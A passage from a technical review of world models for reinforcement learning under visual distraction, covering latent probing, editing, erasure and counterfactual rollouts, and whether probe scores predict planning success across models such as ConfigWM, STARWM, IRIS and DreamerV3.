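r = \frac{1}{\sqrt 9} \approx 0.33 ,
$$

a fall of 0.67 without any loss of position information. A planner can manage without knowing in advance which ball is the target, since its actions move only that ball.

For retrieval, Shen and colleagues used cosine similarity to search 400 clean states for the clean version of each distracted image. ConfigWM continued to retrieve well in all three environments as the number of distractors grew, and Shen and colleagues report an average gain of 75.5% over existing methods. The baselines are again at a disadvantage because, without the query, they cannot tell which object appears in the clean version.

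Planning is the better test of whether ConfigWM's code stays in place. With a projector and dynamics model trained only on scenes without distractors, ConfigWM reached the goal in Two-Room in 97.3% of trials without distractors and 96.7% with eight. In Push-T, success fell from 49.3% to 36.7%. Retraining with eight distractors made little difference (94.0% in Two-Room and 36.0% in Push-T), so a shift in the code is probably not the main thing limiting ConfigWM in Push-T. Its robustness may lower its success in that environment, since LeWorldModel succeeded in 81.3% of trials without distractors.

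Decoding shows how the query changes the representation. Shen and colleagues trained one decoder per environment on the frozen encoder's output, without giving it the query. They encoded the same cluttered image with different colour queries. In Push-T, each decoded image showed the agent, the goal and the block of the named colour, and mostly left out the other blocks. Because the decoder never received the query, these differences must have come through the encoder's output. As with other decoded images, the missing blocks are weaker evidence than the ones that appear. The decoder also uses the features before the projector reduces them to the 192 numbers that the planner uses.

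Giving the planner a query for the wrong colour shows that these differences affect behaviour. The next table gives success rates in per cent, with each mismatched figure averaged over eight wrong colours:

| Environment | Random policy | Correct query, 1–8 distractors | Mismatched query, 1–8 distractors | Correct query, 8 distractors | Mismatched query, 8 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 30.0 | 96.6 | 34.6 | 94.7 | 24.9 |
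| Push-T | 4.0 | 39.2 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 7.2 |
| Cube | 53.3 | 67.5 | 49.9 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| Average | 29.1 | 67.8 | 31.6 | 66.2 | 26.3 |

Wrong queries that name a colour absent from the scene do not explain the fall from 67.8% to 31.6% with one distractor. Each distractor has its own colour, so seven of the eight wrong queries name an absent colour in that setting. With eight distractors, every wrong colour is present, and the fall is slightly larger. The size of the fall also depended on the colour named in the query. When the target in Two-Room was red, success was 46.6% with the query "orange ball" and 29.4% with "blue ball", perhaps because the encoder does not fully separate red from orange.

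These queries require the encoder to represent colour. A matched pair for the red-ball task may change the background or turn a blue distractor green, but the target must stay red and no other ball may be red. If the red ball swaps colours with another ball, the two images show different task-relevant states and their latents should differ. The test needs pairs like this too, because an encoder that maps every image to the same latent would pass a test that measured only similarity.

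Shen and colleagues also trained the query-driven encoder on real images from robot and household videos, using an image-editing model to insert irrelevant objects. They then used linear classifiers to detect the inserted objects and the task-relevant objects in each image patch. Averaged over four pretrained encoders, average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.37 for the inserted objects, but only from 0.61 to 0.60 for the task-relevant ones. The test set contained only 60 cases, and the experiment did not include planning.

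## Editing latents and inputs to test what the model uses

A probe is separate from the world model, so it can recover variables from the latent even if the dynamics model never uses them. For example, a probe accurately read the object's random position in NoisyShape from DreamerV3's latents, though the dynamics model probably never uses that position.

In a linear dynamics model, a probe can read information from the latent that the model doesn't use for prediction. If $\hat z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t$, adding a vector $\delta$ to the current latent changes the prediction by $A\delta$ and the reading of a probe with weights $w$ by $w^\top\delta$. $w^\top\delta$ can be large even when $A\delta$ is zero, in which case the probe's reading changes but the prediction stays the same. Researchers can test for this by editing the latent until the probe's reading changes, running the model forward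 and checking whether the predictions change to match.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) cites Othello-GPT as a precedent, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from earlier moves. It never received an image of the board, but probes could read the state of each square from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit that board.

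### The smallest edit

Suppose a linear probe reads $w^\top z + b$ and the target reading is $y^*$. The smallest change to the latent that produces this reading is

$$
z' = z + \frac{y^* - w^\top z - b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .
$$

For $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and $z = (1, 1)$, the probe reads $3 + 4 = 7$. To reach a target of 12, the reading has to rise by 5. The edit therefore adds $5/25 = 0.2$ times $w$, which gives

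$$
z' = (1, 1) + 0.2\,(3, 4) = (1.6,\ 1.8), \qquad 3(1.6) + 4(1.8) = 12 .
$$

This edit has length 1. No shorter edit can work, because a change $\delta$ raises the reading by at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert = 5\lVert\delta\rVert$.

The smallest edit to a latent that changes a probe's reading can also change other variables. Suppose the latent is $(p + d,\ d)$, where $p$ is the agent's position and $d$ describes the background. The probe for position has weights $(1, -1)$. The smallest edit that raises its reading by 1 adds $(0.5, -0.5)$ to the latent, which also lowers $d$ by 0.5. If the agent had moved by 1, the latent would have changed by $(1, 0)$.

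With a linear probe for each variable that should stay fixed, researchers can rule out such side effects on the readings. Let the rows of $W$ be the probes' weights and let $c$ list the desired changes in their readings. The smallest edit that produces exactly these changes is

$$
\delta = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} c ,
$$

provided that no probe's weights are a combination of the others'. In the example, the probes are $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, the desired changes are $(1, 0)$, and the formula gives $\delta = (1, 0)$. It cannot protect variables for which nobody has trained a probe.

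A high probe score doesn't guarantee that an edit will have any effect. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. A linear probe on the first layer of the model's language component recovered how much of the task remained with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They used nearly the same formula to shift progress at that layer by 0.2 of the task. Probes on later layers gave the same readings as before the edit, and the edited actions stayed far from those for the later point in the task. However, π0.5 is a policy, not a world model, and an edit at another layer might have worked.

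### Running the model forward

The evidence for whether the model uses the edited information comes from the rollout that follows, since the formula guarantees the edited reading either way. Researchers need to measure whether the predictions change as intended, whether anything else changes, and what happens after a random edit of equal length.

Sood and Lee (2026), in *FORCE*, compare the change that an edit causes in the model with the change that the same edit causes in the simulator:

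$$
\Delta \hat y = \hat y_{\text{edited}} - \hat y_{\text{unedited}}, \qquad
\Delta y^* = y^*_{\text{edited}} - y^*_{\text{unedited}} .
$$

Their model infers a separate latent for each pair of objects, which describes, for example, a spring between them. They remove such a connection, alter it or copy it to another pair. The rollout's ordinary prediction error was 1.5 to 11 times the true effect of an edit, so comparing only the final positions would hardly have shown whether the edit had worked. Subtracting the unedited rollout from the edited one removes much of this error.

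Their score is the average cosine between the two changes, with zero for objects that should have responded but did not. Cosine ignores size, so an object that moves in the right direction but only a tenth of the correct distance still scores 1. The ratio $\Delta\hat y^\top \Delta y^* / \lVert\Delta y^*\rVert^2$ would be 0.1 for that object.

The scores were between 0.19 and 0.37 when the model worked from video, and between 0.57 and 0.85 when Sood and Lee trained and tested it on exact positions. When they added noise to the exact positions, the learned dynamics became worse than assuming free motion once the error exceeded about 1.7 pixels. The model's errors in locating objects from video were about 3.8 pixels. A model can therefore respond weakly to an edit because it started from an inaccurate state, not because it ignores the edited variable.

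An edit also has to last long enough to affect the rollout. Sood and Lee hold the edited latent fixed during the rollout, because many models with separate object latents recompute the interactions at every step and would overwrite the edit. In DreamerV3, a new image could similarly correct an edited position through the posterior. An open-loop rollout avoids this because it runs without new images.

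Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, show why the random edit is necessary. Their model has a latent of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding discs from noisy numerical measurements rather than images. They recorded 1,024 examples of how the latent changed when one disc's velocity changed, then extracted the directions that accounted for most of the change. They used a linear map to compute an edit within these directions from the true state and the requested change in velocity, applied the edit once and ran the model forward for 12 steps.

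Four was the smallest number of directions Liu and Chen tried that passed their tests. On three newly trained models, the procedure met all its criteria in two and narrowly missed one criterion in the third. Random edits of equal length failed in all three. When Liu and Chen shifted a disc's position instead, the edit passed the basic accuracy test in all three models they tried, but so did the controls, a random edit and no edit at all, so passing that test was not evidence that the position edit worked.

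After one step, only 2% to 3% of the velocity edits' measured influence remained in the four edited directions, and the rest had spread through the latent. Probing only those directions later in the rollout would therefore miss most of the effect. The model's training data included trajectories with altered velocities, which may have made the model easier to edit than one trained only on ordinary recordings.

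### Editing the agent and the background

Testing a model under visual distraction requires at least two edits. Editing the agent's position should change the predicted motion and the chosen actions. Editing the background should change neither, though a reconstruction-based model may still predict a different background image. The table lists the possible results, where "yes" means the edit had a clearly larger effect than a random edit.

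| Position edit changes motion and actions | Background edit changes them | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model uses the position and ignores the edited part of the background code. |
| Yes | Yes | The background interferes, or the background edit also altered the position. |
| No | Yes | Predictions depend on the background, and no dependence on the position has shown up. |
| No | No | The model may use neither, or the edits may have missed the codes that it uses. |

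Researchers can change the background in a latent with a simple method based on matched images. They encode the same set of states under two backgrounds, average the latents for each and add the difference between the averages to a new latent. The formula for one probe does not apply directly here because a background video is not a single number. The same method works for the agent's position if they average over backgrounds and compare two positions. This method misses any background effect that varies with the state.

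For DreamerV3, researchers can measure the change in actions by comparing the actor's action probabilities before and after the edit. For a planner that samples random action sequences, they should use the same samples both times so that chance differences in the search don't look like an effect of the edit. A mismatch with the goal image's background can itself mislead the planner, so they should first edit the starting latent alone and then edit the starting and goal latents together.

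Researchers can also edit the input instead of the latent. Chen and colleagues painted unfamiliar objects out of the image, and Shen and colleagues gave ConfigWM a query for the wrong colour. A real image with a different background is more like what the model saw in training than an artificial latent is. But an input edit affects every later part of the model, so it does not show which part of the latent was responsible for the result.

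Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, describe an input test that concentrates on what the model predicts an action will do. They run the model once with the action $a$ and once with a reference action $a_0$, usually doing nothing, and subtract the results. They repeat this for an image with the same state and a different background $b'$:

$$
\Delta \hat z(b) = \hat z(a, b) - \hat z(a_0, b), \qquad
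\text{sensitivity} = \lVert \Delta \hat z(b) - \Delta \hat z(b') \rVert^2 .
$$

If a background only adds a constant to every predicted latent, the constant cancels, so the measure isolates backgrounds that change the action's predicted effect. Resani and Shi also train on such comparisons. In a simulated robot environment, this training lowered the sensitivity by 66% relative to a model trained on the same data without the comparisons. A model that ignored actions completely would have a sensitivity of zero, so it is also necessary to check that the predicted effects are right. Training on the comparisons reduced the error in those effects by about 20% in tests where the physics differed from training.

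### Edits to IRIS on Breakout

Zhang's study tested edits on a world model trained on images. It compared IRIS, which converts each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts later tokens with a transformer, and DIAMOND, which generates frames by gradually removing noise. Both had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The true positions and scores came from the games' memory, and each probe used 10,000 frames per game. The table gives the best $R^2$ for Breakout over all layers.

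| Variable | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, MLP | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, the ball's position is the informative variable to probe, because raw pixels already give the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly. Linear probes recovered the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND.

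Zhang then edited the activations in layer 5 of IRIS while it predicted Breakout frames. Each edit added $\alpha\hat w$, where $\hat w$ is a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ goes up to 40. Zhang measured the KL divergence between the predicted token probabilities before and after each edit. It rose with the size of the edit, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these variables and does not merely encode them.

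That correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. For small edits in any direction, the KL divergence grows roughly as $\alpha^2$, provided the predictions respond at all. If $\alpha$ takes evenly spread values between zero and some maximum, its correlation with $\alpha^2$ is

$$
r = \sqrt{\tfrac{15}{16}} \approx 0.968 .
$$

A random direction could therefore produce the same correlation, and Zhang reports no random edits of equal size to rule this out.

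The effects on the ball were also tiny. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was about 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. If these figures are in nats, the edits shifted at most about 3% and 13% of the probability between tokens. Zhang takes the difference as a sign that IRIS relies more on the paddle. But edits of equal length in the latent can represent very different distances on the screen, so a fair comparison would move both by the same number of pixels.

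KL divergence also doesn't show how the prediction changed, because it would rise in the same way if the predicted ball moved left, moved right or disappeared. A direct test would decode the predicted frames and measure whether the ball had moved to the position indicated by the edited probe reading. Zhang did not report such a test, or any edits to DIAMOND. The study gives good evidence that the ball's position is readable, but little evidence that either model uses it in the form the probe found.

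### Erasing a variable

Erasing a variable from the latent tests whether the predictions get worse without it. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021, researchers remove a property from the activations and measure how the model's output changes. For a world model, erasing the agent's position should make the predicted motion less accurate, while erasing the background should not.

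Removing a variable completely is harder than setting one probe to zero. Take the latent $(p + d,\ d)$ again, with $p$ and $d$ independent and both with mean 0 and variance 1. Projecting out the position probe's direction $(1, -1)$ gives

$$
\left(d + \tfrac{p}{2},\ d + \tfrac{p}{2}\right).
$$

The old probe now always outputs zero, but a new probe can still explain 20% of the variance in the position. INLP, one of the erasure methods Liu and Chen list alongside amnesic probing, trains a new probe after each projection and projects again until nothing is linearly readable. Here the second projection would remove everything left, including the background. Any damage to the predictions could then come from losing the position or the background.

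LEACE, a method from 2023, avoids this problem by using the covariance $c = \operatorname{Cov}(z, p)$ between the latent and the variable. For a single variable and latents with mean zero, it amounts to

$$
z' = z - \frac{w^\top z}{w^\top c}\,c ,
$$

where $w$ holds the weights of the best linear probe. In the example, $c = (1, 0)$ and the result is $(d, d)$. The position is gone and the background is intact. If position and background are correlated in the data, however, $c$ also includes part of the background's code, and erasing one variable damages the other. Rendering every state with every background prevents this, as it does for probes.

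Both methods remove only what a linear probe could read. A dynamics network may still extract the position nonlinearly, so unchanged predictions do not prove that it ignores the position. Researchers should train a strong nonlinear probe on the erased latents to check for remaining position information, and erase random directions with the same variance as a control.

Zhang also tried a cruder form of erasure, replacing each of IRIS's 16 tokens in turn with zero, the average token or a random one. All three replacements gave similar rankings of the tokens. Replacing the token that covers the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, with a KL divergence above 1 and changes to about half of the predicted tokens. This effect is hundreds of times that of the ball edits. But because the replacement removes everything in one region of the image, it shows only that IRIS uses something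 there, not which variable it uses.

### Swapping parts between images

Swapping takes one part of a latent from another image, so the inserted values at least come from a real scene. If the matrix $P$ projects onto the directions that hold the chosen variable, inserting that variable from image $Y$ into image $X$ gives

$$
z' = (I - P)\,z_X + P\,z_Y .
$$

Zhang and colleagues swapped parts of STARWM's latents between images with distracting video backgrounds. They needed no projection because STARWM keeps the object description, background stream and attention map separate. Images decoded from mixtures of two source frames showed the object from one frame on the background of the other, at the position given by whichever attention map they used. Each swap changed only the object, the background or the position.

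The composites show that the decoder can combine the parts in ways that did not occur in either source frame. But much of the separation follows from how the decoder works:

$$
\hat F = M \odot \bigl(\bar A^\top \hat e\bigr) + (1 - M) \odot \hat F_{\text{bg}} .
$$

Here $\hat e$ is the object description decoded from the latent, $\bar A$ is the attention map, $M$ is the total attention at each location and $\hat F_{\text{bg}}$ comes from the background stream. The formula places the object according to the attention map, even though the latent may also contain a position. The fact that $\hat e$ carries the object's appearance is more informative, because the model had to learn this in training.

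Zhang and colleagues decoded the composites but did not run them through the dynamics model, so the images show only what the decoder uses, not what the dynamics model does. Swapping the background stream could not affect a rollout, since the dynamics model never receives it. A more useful test would swap the object's latent, apply a sequence of actions and check whether the predicted colour, shape and size follow from the inserted object. Testing for leftover background information would require editing the latent that does enter the dynamics model.

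### Edits outside the range of real latents

A swapped or edited latent may be unlike any that an image would produce. The model's response to it, whether odd or as expected, may then reveal little about how the model normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the latents for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a latent outside the disc, at distance $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce latents outside the natural range for almost every shape, the exception being boxes aligned to the axes. They also measured departures from the natural range for three common kinds of edit in language models.

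Some departures are harmless. If $Av = 0$ in the linear dynamics model above, adding $v$ doesn't change the prediction, however unusual the resulting latent is. An edit is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs.

In another example by Grant and colleagues, a small network classifies an input as A if the sum of three units is positive. Each class has two possible latents. They edit the class B latents by adding the difference between the two class averages:

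| Latent | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the classification to A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive for every real latent. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the first edit worked through the network's normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can have no visible effect in one context and change the output in another, which is a reason to repeat each edit with several backgrounds when testing a world model under distraction.

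Researchers can measure how unusual an edited latent is by its Mahalanobis distance from the real ones,

$$
D = \sqrt{(z' - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z' - \mu)} ,
$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of real latents. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, flags edited activations with $D > 2$ by default. That threshold would be useless for LeWorldModel. If its 192 numbers had the Gaussian distribution that its training aims for, a typical real latent would have $D \approx \sqrt{192} \approx 13.9$. Comparing $D$ with its distribution over held-out real latents avoids the problem.

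A latent can be unrealistic even when $D$ is small. For example, if the latents of a pendulum form a ring, the centre of the ring has $D = 0$, although no image of the pendulum produces it. With a simulator, one can render the intended state, encode the image, and compare the resulting real latent with the edited one. It also helps to roll out the model from both latents. If the model responds correctly to the real latent but not to the edited one, the edit is probably at fault.

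### Redundant codes and objects that resist editing

An edit can also fail because the latent is redundant. Suppose the latent stores the agent's position twice, as $(p,\ p + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a little independent noise. The best probe uses only the first number because it is exact. If the dynamics model uses only the second, editing or erasing the first changes nothing, and we would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the position. If the dynamics model averages the two, editing the first moves the agent half as far as intended.

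LeWorldModel's latents may be redundant in this way. In an informal experiment described in the blog post *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, Kabeli trained a linear probe for the arm's position in Push-T (the arm is the round agent that pushes the block), removed the probe's direction, and repeated the process until the position was no longer readable. This took about 21 rounds, so erasing a single direction would leave much of the information in place. The latent doesn't necessarily contain 21 full copies of the position, since some of the directions may carry only weak traces of it.

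Kabeli's main aim was to move the arm and the T-shaped block by editing activations in LeWorldModel's encoder. Kabeli used ten fixed frames with both objects near the centre and trained small networks to read their positions and the block's angle from the latent. These networks had an $R^2$ of at least 0.984 on held-out data. Selectivity compared the change in the target variable with the changes in the others, so a value near 1 means all the variables changed about equally.

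Adding a multiple of a ridge probe's weights moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels while the decoded scene stayed coherent. Using the difference between the average activations for left and right positions was less selective, with a selectivity score of about 2. Swapping parts of the activations between frames reached a score of 5.49 for moving the arm left, but only if the block had the same angle in both frames. Editing single features failed. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

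None of the methods moved the block without moving the arm nearly as much. Kabeli attributes this to the training data, in which the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the encoder never had to separate the two. This may contribute, but it cannot fully explain the result, because the readout networks located both objects accurately on held-out data, which would be difficult if the latent did not distinguish their positions. A more likely problem is that the chosen directions also affect the arm. One could test this by rendering two images that differ only in the block's position and using the difference between their activations as the edit. One could also use the formula above for several probes to hold the arm's reading fixed.

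State could also be read from earlier encoder layers than those where it could be edited selectively. A linear probe already recovered the block's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.73 in the first layer, but edits were hardly more selective than random ones until the last few layers. All these results concern the encoder. Kabeli did not change the dynamics model and measured the effects of edits with the readout networks, so the experiment does not show whether a rollout would continue from the arm's new position, or whether the arm would push the block from there.

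### The missing experiment

We found no published experiment that edits a world model's latent under visual distraction and then runs the model forward. STARWM decodes composites with distracting backgrounds but doesn't run the model forward from them. Liu and Chen do run the model forward after their edits, but they don't use images. AD3's mixed recordings, described earlier, come closest because they combine two robots' movements in one rollout. However, they change the actions the model receives, not the latent.

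The missing experiment needs a simulator that can render the same state under any background. Researchers would freeze several trained models, including DreamerV3, STARWM and a JEPA, and encode 200 states under each of 20 backgrounds. Some states and backgrounds would serve to construct the edits and the rest to test them. Each test latent would receive the following changes:

| Change | Expected effect on the agent's predicted path | Expected effect on actions |
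|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Move the agent by a set distance, with the background reading fixed | The change that the simulator produces | The change that the new position calls for |
| Replace the background, with the position reading fixed | None | None |
| Random edit of the same length as each edit above | Little, and in no consistent direction | Little |
| Latent of a real image with the agent moved | The change that the simulator produces | The change that the new position calls for |
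| Latent of a real image with the new background | None | None |

The models would then predict 15 steps with the same recorded actions. The researchers would use probes trained on predicted latents to decode the agent's path, then compare the change in that path with the change in the simulator. For a model with memory, such as DreamerV3, the edit must cover both $h_t$ and $z_t$, and the real comparison images must show the whole history under the new conditions.

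The results should be reported in pixels so they can be compared with the task's tolerance. In Push-T, a background edit that shifts the agent's predicted position by 2 pixels is unlikely to matter, while a shift of 20 pixels would use up the whole tolerance for success. Running the test separately for fixed backgrounds, sequential video, random frames and moving lookalikes would show which of these affect the dynamics model's predictions. In a JEPA trained on fixed backgrounds, the latent may contain too little information about the agent for the position edit to be possible. Tests with real images would still show whether the model's predictions depend on the background.

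## Do good probe scores go with good control?

Training a probe takes far less computation than running an agent through hundreds of trials. If probe scores predicted success at control, researchers could use them to compare models and run full trials only on the best candidates. Two studies report strong correlations between representation scores and control, but the strength of this evidence depends on which models and scenes they compared.

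### Nine encoders on the same scenes

In *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) compared nine pretrained image encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion. They trained linear layers on top of each frozen encoder to predict the simulator's state, which included the lighting, the robot arm's pose, and each object's position, orientation, size and material. For each variable, they rescaled the prediction scores so that the worst encoder had 0 and the best had 1, then averaged over the variables. Separately, they trained a policy on top of each frozen encoder to imitate 50 demonstrations per task.

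The table shows how this average and two other ways of choosing an encoder correlated with the policies' success. One is to train a policy on only five demonstrations per task. The other is to measure how well the encoder supports segmentation, which means labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to.

| Benchmark | State prediction | Five-demonstration policy | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
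| MetaWorld | 0.691 | 0.650 | −0.268 |
| RoboCasa | 0.760 | 0.243 | 0.527 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 0.871 | 0.624 | −0.475 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 0.688 | −0.128 | 0.048 |
| Average | 0.753 | 0.347 | −0.042 |

All nine encoders processed the same scenes within each benchmark, so differences in scene difficulty cannot have produced these correlations. But a correlation of 0.69 from only nine independent encoders has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.93. The agreement between benchmarks strengthens the evidence, although they share the same encoders.

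Dong and colleagues also measured how costly the ranking mistakes would be. With $R_i$ as the success rate of encoder $i$ and $S_i$ as its state score, they computed

$$
\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\, \lvert R_i - R_j\rvert\; \mathbf 1\bigl[(S_i < S_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\bigr].
$$

For each encoder, this measure finds the largest gap in success among its wrongly ordered pairs, then averages those gaps across encoders, so lower is better. The full state score gave 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. For the WidowX robot, object orientation alone gave 0.032, compared with 0.069 for the full score and 0.126 for object position alone. The variable that best predicts control therefore seems to differ between tasks, and averaging all variables can hide it.

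These results concern encoders and imitation policies, which had no dynamics model that could make wrong predictions and used no distance to a goal latent. Dong and colleagues also gave the linear layers a box around each object and averaged the encoder's features inside it, so their score does not test whether an encoder can tell the target from lookalikes. A world model that compresses the scene into a single vector has no such boxes to separate the objects.

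### ConfigWM's correlation of 0.89

Shen and colleagues ran a similar analysis on world models under distraction. They tested six methods with one to eight distractors, giving 48 combinations per environment, and correlated each combination's probe score with its planning success. The correlation averaged 0.89 over their three environments. The score for retrieving the matching clean image also reached 0.89.

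Pooling different numbers of distractors can produce a high correlation even if the probe ranks the models wrongly every time. In this invented example, model A always has the better probe score and the lower success rate:

| Distractors | Model | Probe score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | 0.9 | 80% |
| One | B | 0.8 | 90% |
| Eight | A | 0.5 | 30% |
| Eight | B | 0.4 | 40% |

Over the four rows, the correlation is 0.90, because adding distractors lowers both scores. A within-level comparison removes this effect. Let $x_{m\ell}$ be the probe score of model $m$ with $\ell$ distractors, $y_{m\ell}$ its success rate, and $\bar x_\ell$ and $\bar y_\ell$ the averages over models at that level. Then

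$$
r_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_{m,\ell} (x_{m\ell} - \bar x_\ell)(y_{m\ell} - \bar y_\ell)}{\sqrt{\sum_{m,\ell} (x_{m\ell} - \bar x_\ell)^2 \;\sum_{m,\ell} (y_{m\ell} - \bar y_\ell)^2}} ,
$$

which is −1 in the example.

Shen and colleagues do not report how probe scores correlate with success within each level. Their appendix lists every success rate but gives the probe scores for each level only as plots. The success rates show that the number of distractors accounts for only 2% to 5% of the variance in success among the 48 combinations, so it is a minor problem here.

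The choice of methods is a much bigger problem. Two of the six methods are versions of ConfigWM, whose encoder receives a query and was trained on clean images of the target. The last column shows how success over the same 48 combinations correlates with a crude score that ignores the probe and gives these two versions a 1 and the other four methods a 0.

| Environment | Mean success, ConfigWM versions | Mean success, other methods | Correlation of the crude score |
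|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 96.7% | 44.4% | 0.89 |
| Push-T | 40.8% | 6.3% | 0.92 |
| Cube | 62.5% | 50.6% | 0.80 |

The average is 0.87, almost as high as the probe's 0.89. The published correlation is therefore good evidence that ConfigWM has better probe scores and planning than the other methods, but weak evidence that a probe could rank two ordinary world models. Even a high correlation within each level would not show that it could, because the gap between ConfigWM and the other methods would produce one at every level.

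A better test would use only the four other methods. In Push-T and the cube task, most of their results are close to those of a random policy, so there is little to rank. Results vary more in Two-Room, where DINOv2-WM's success fell from 93.3% with one distractor to 52.7% with eight, when it trained at the same level each time. Including clean scenes, which the published correlation leaves out, would also help. In clean Push-T scenes, success ranged from 34.0% to 81.3%, and LeWorldModel did much better than ConfigWM.

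ConfigWM's probe score barely changed between zero and eight distractors, but its planning got worse. Success fell from 49.3% to 36.0% in Push-T and from 83.3% to 68.0% in the cube task, though the cube results varied widely between seeds.

### Training a latent to contain the state

Researchers can also put more state information into the latent and see whether control improves. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* does this for LeWorldModel in the bouncing-ball scenes, where distances between latents did not reflect the controlled ball's position.

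The method adds an auxiliary head, a two-layer network $A$ that predicts a description $y$ of the objects from the latent during training:

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} = \lVert A(z) - y \rVert^2, \qquad
y = \sum_i \bigl[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\bigr].
$$

Here $b_i$ lists the centre, width and height of the box around object $i$, and $W$ is a fixed set of frequencies. Because $y$ is a sum over objects, identical balls can be listed in any order. The researchers apply the loss to both encoded and predicted latents and remove the head before planning.

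The next table gives results for goals four steps away. The correlations compare the distance between two latents with the difference in the controlled ball's position.

| Balls that move by themselves | Success without head | Success with head | Correlation without head | Correlation with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 92.4% | −0.010 | 0.431 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 81.2% | −0.004 | 0.405 |
| 6 | 1.9% | 67.2% | 0.017 | 0.380 |

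Dong and colleagues found a smaller benefit of the same kind. When they fine-tuned five encoders on MetaWorld, adding a state-prediction loss to the policy loss raised success rates by 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points.

These experiments are good evidence that training a latent to contain the relevant state can improve control. They do not show that probe scores predict control in a model trained without the auxiliary loss, because the loss changes the model. The loss may improve control by making the dynamics easier to learn or by changing the distances the planner uses, and a probe does not measure either effect.

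The researchers kept the head shallow because the original failure returned when they made it slightly deeper. A deeper head can probably extract the positions from a latent whose distances barely reflect them, so a probe of the same depth might score well on a latent of little use to the planner.

On four standard tasks, the head raised success by only 2.0 to 4.8 percentage points. With 250 trials per result, each gain is less than two standard errors. More surprisingly, the correlations with latent distance in Reacher and the cube task were between 0.003 and 0.020 with or without the head, yet the planners succeeded in 84.8% to 89.6% of Reacher trials and 66.4% to 70.0% of cube trials.

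One possible explanation is that the correlation uses pairs of observations from across the whole dataset, whereas these planners had goals reachable within 25 steps. They only needed the latent distance to rank states near the goal. Calculating the correlation only over states the planner might reach from its starting point would test this.

### Similar probe scores, different returns

In STARWM, probe scores did not reflect a large difference in control. Zhang and colleagues trained its attention map in three ways: with the usual self-supervised losses alone, with all losses together, and with the dynamics model's gradients alone. In NoisyShape, probes recovered the object's shape almost perfectly from all three versions. But on control tasks with random video frames, only the version trained with the self-supervised losses alone kept its performance.

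The difference probably didn't show up in NoisyShape because the object that actions change is also the easiest thing in the image to reconstruct, so all three kinds of training emphasise it. On the control tasks, the losses emphasise different regions. A perfect score in a simple test environment is therefore weak evidence of good control in a more complicated one.

Changing the distractor can also reverse the ranking of models. The table compares shape accuracy in NoisyShape with average return over six control tasks. Shape accuracy is measured on encoded latents with random backgrounds.

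| Model | Shape accuracy | Average return, random frames | Average return, sequential video |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARWM | 99.9% | 472 | 437 |
| DreamerV3 | 69.4% | 247 | 165 |
| R2-Dreamer | 37.9% | 140 | 574 |

With random frames, the returns follow the same order as the probe scores. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a match would happen by chance one time in six. With sequential video, R2-Dreamer goes from last to first, in line with its returns of 158 and 936 on the walking task described earlier. The longer training on video may explain part of its rise.

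A single score for robustness to distraction would describe R2-Dreamer poorly. To predict control performance, researchers should at least run the probe with the same kind of distractor as in the control test, and preferably on images from the same task.

A poor return can also be a sign of what the latent lacks. As described earlier, STARWM's ball-in-cup return rose from 98 to 303 once reward also trained its attention map, which suggests that its latent had lacked information about the ball.

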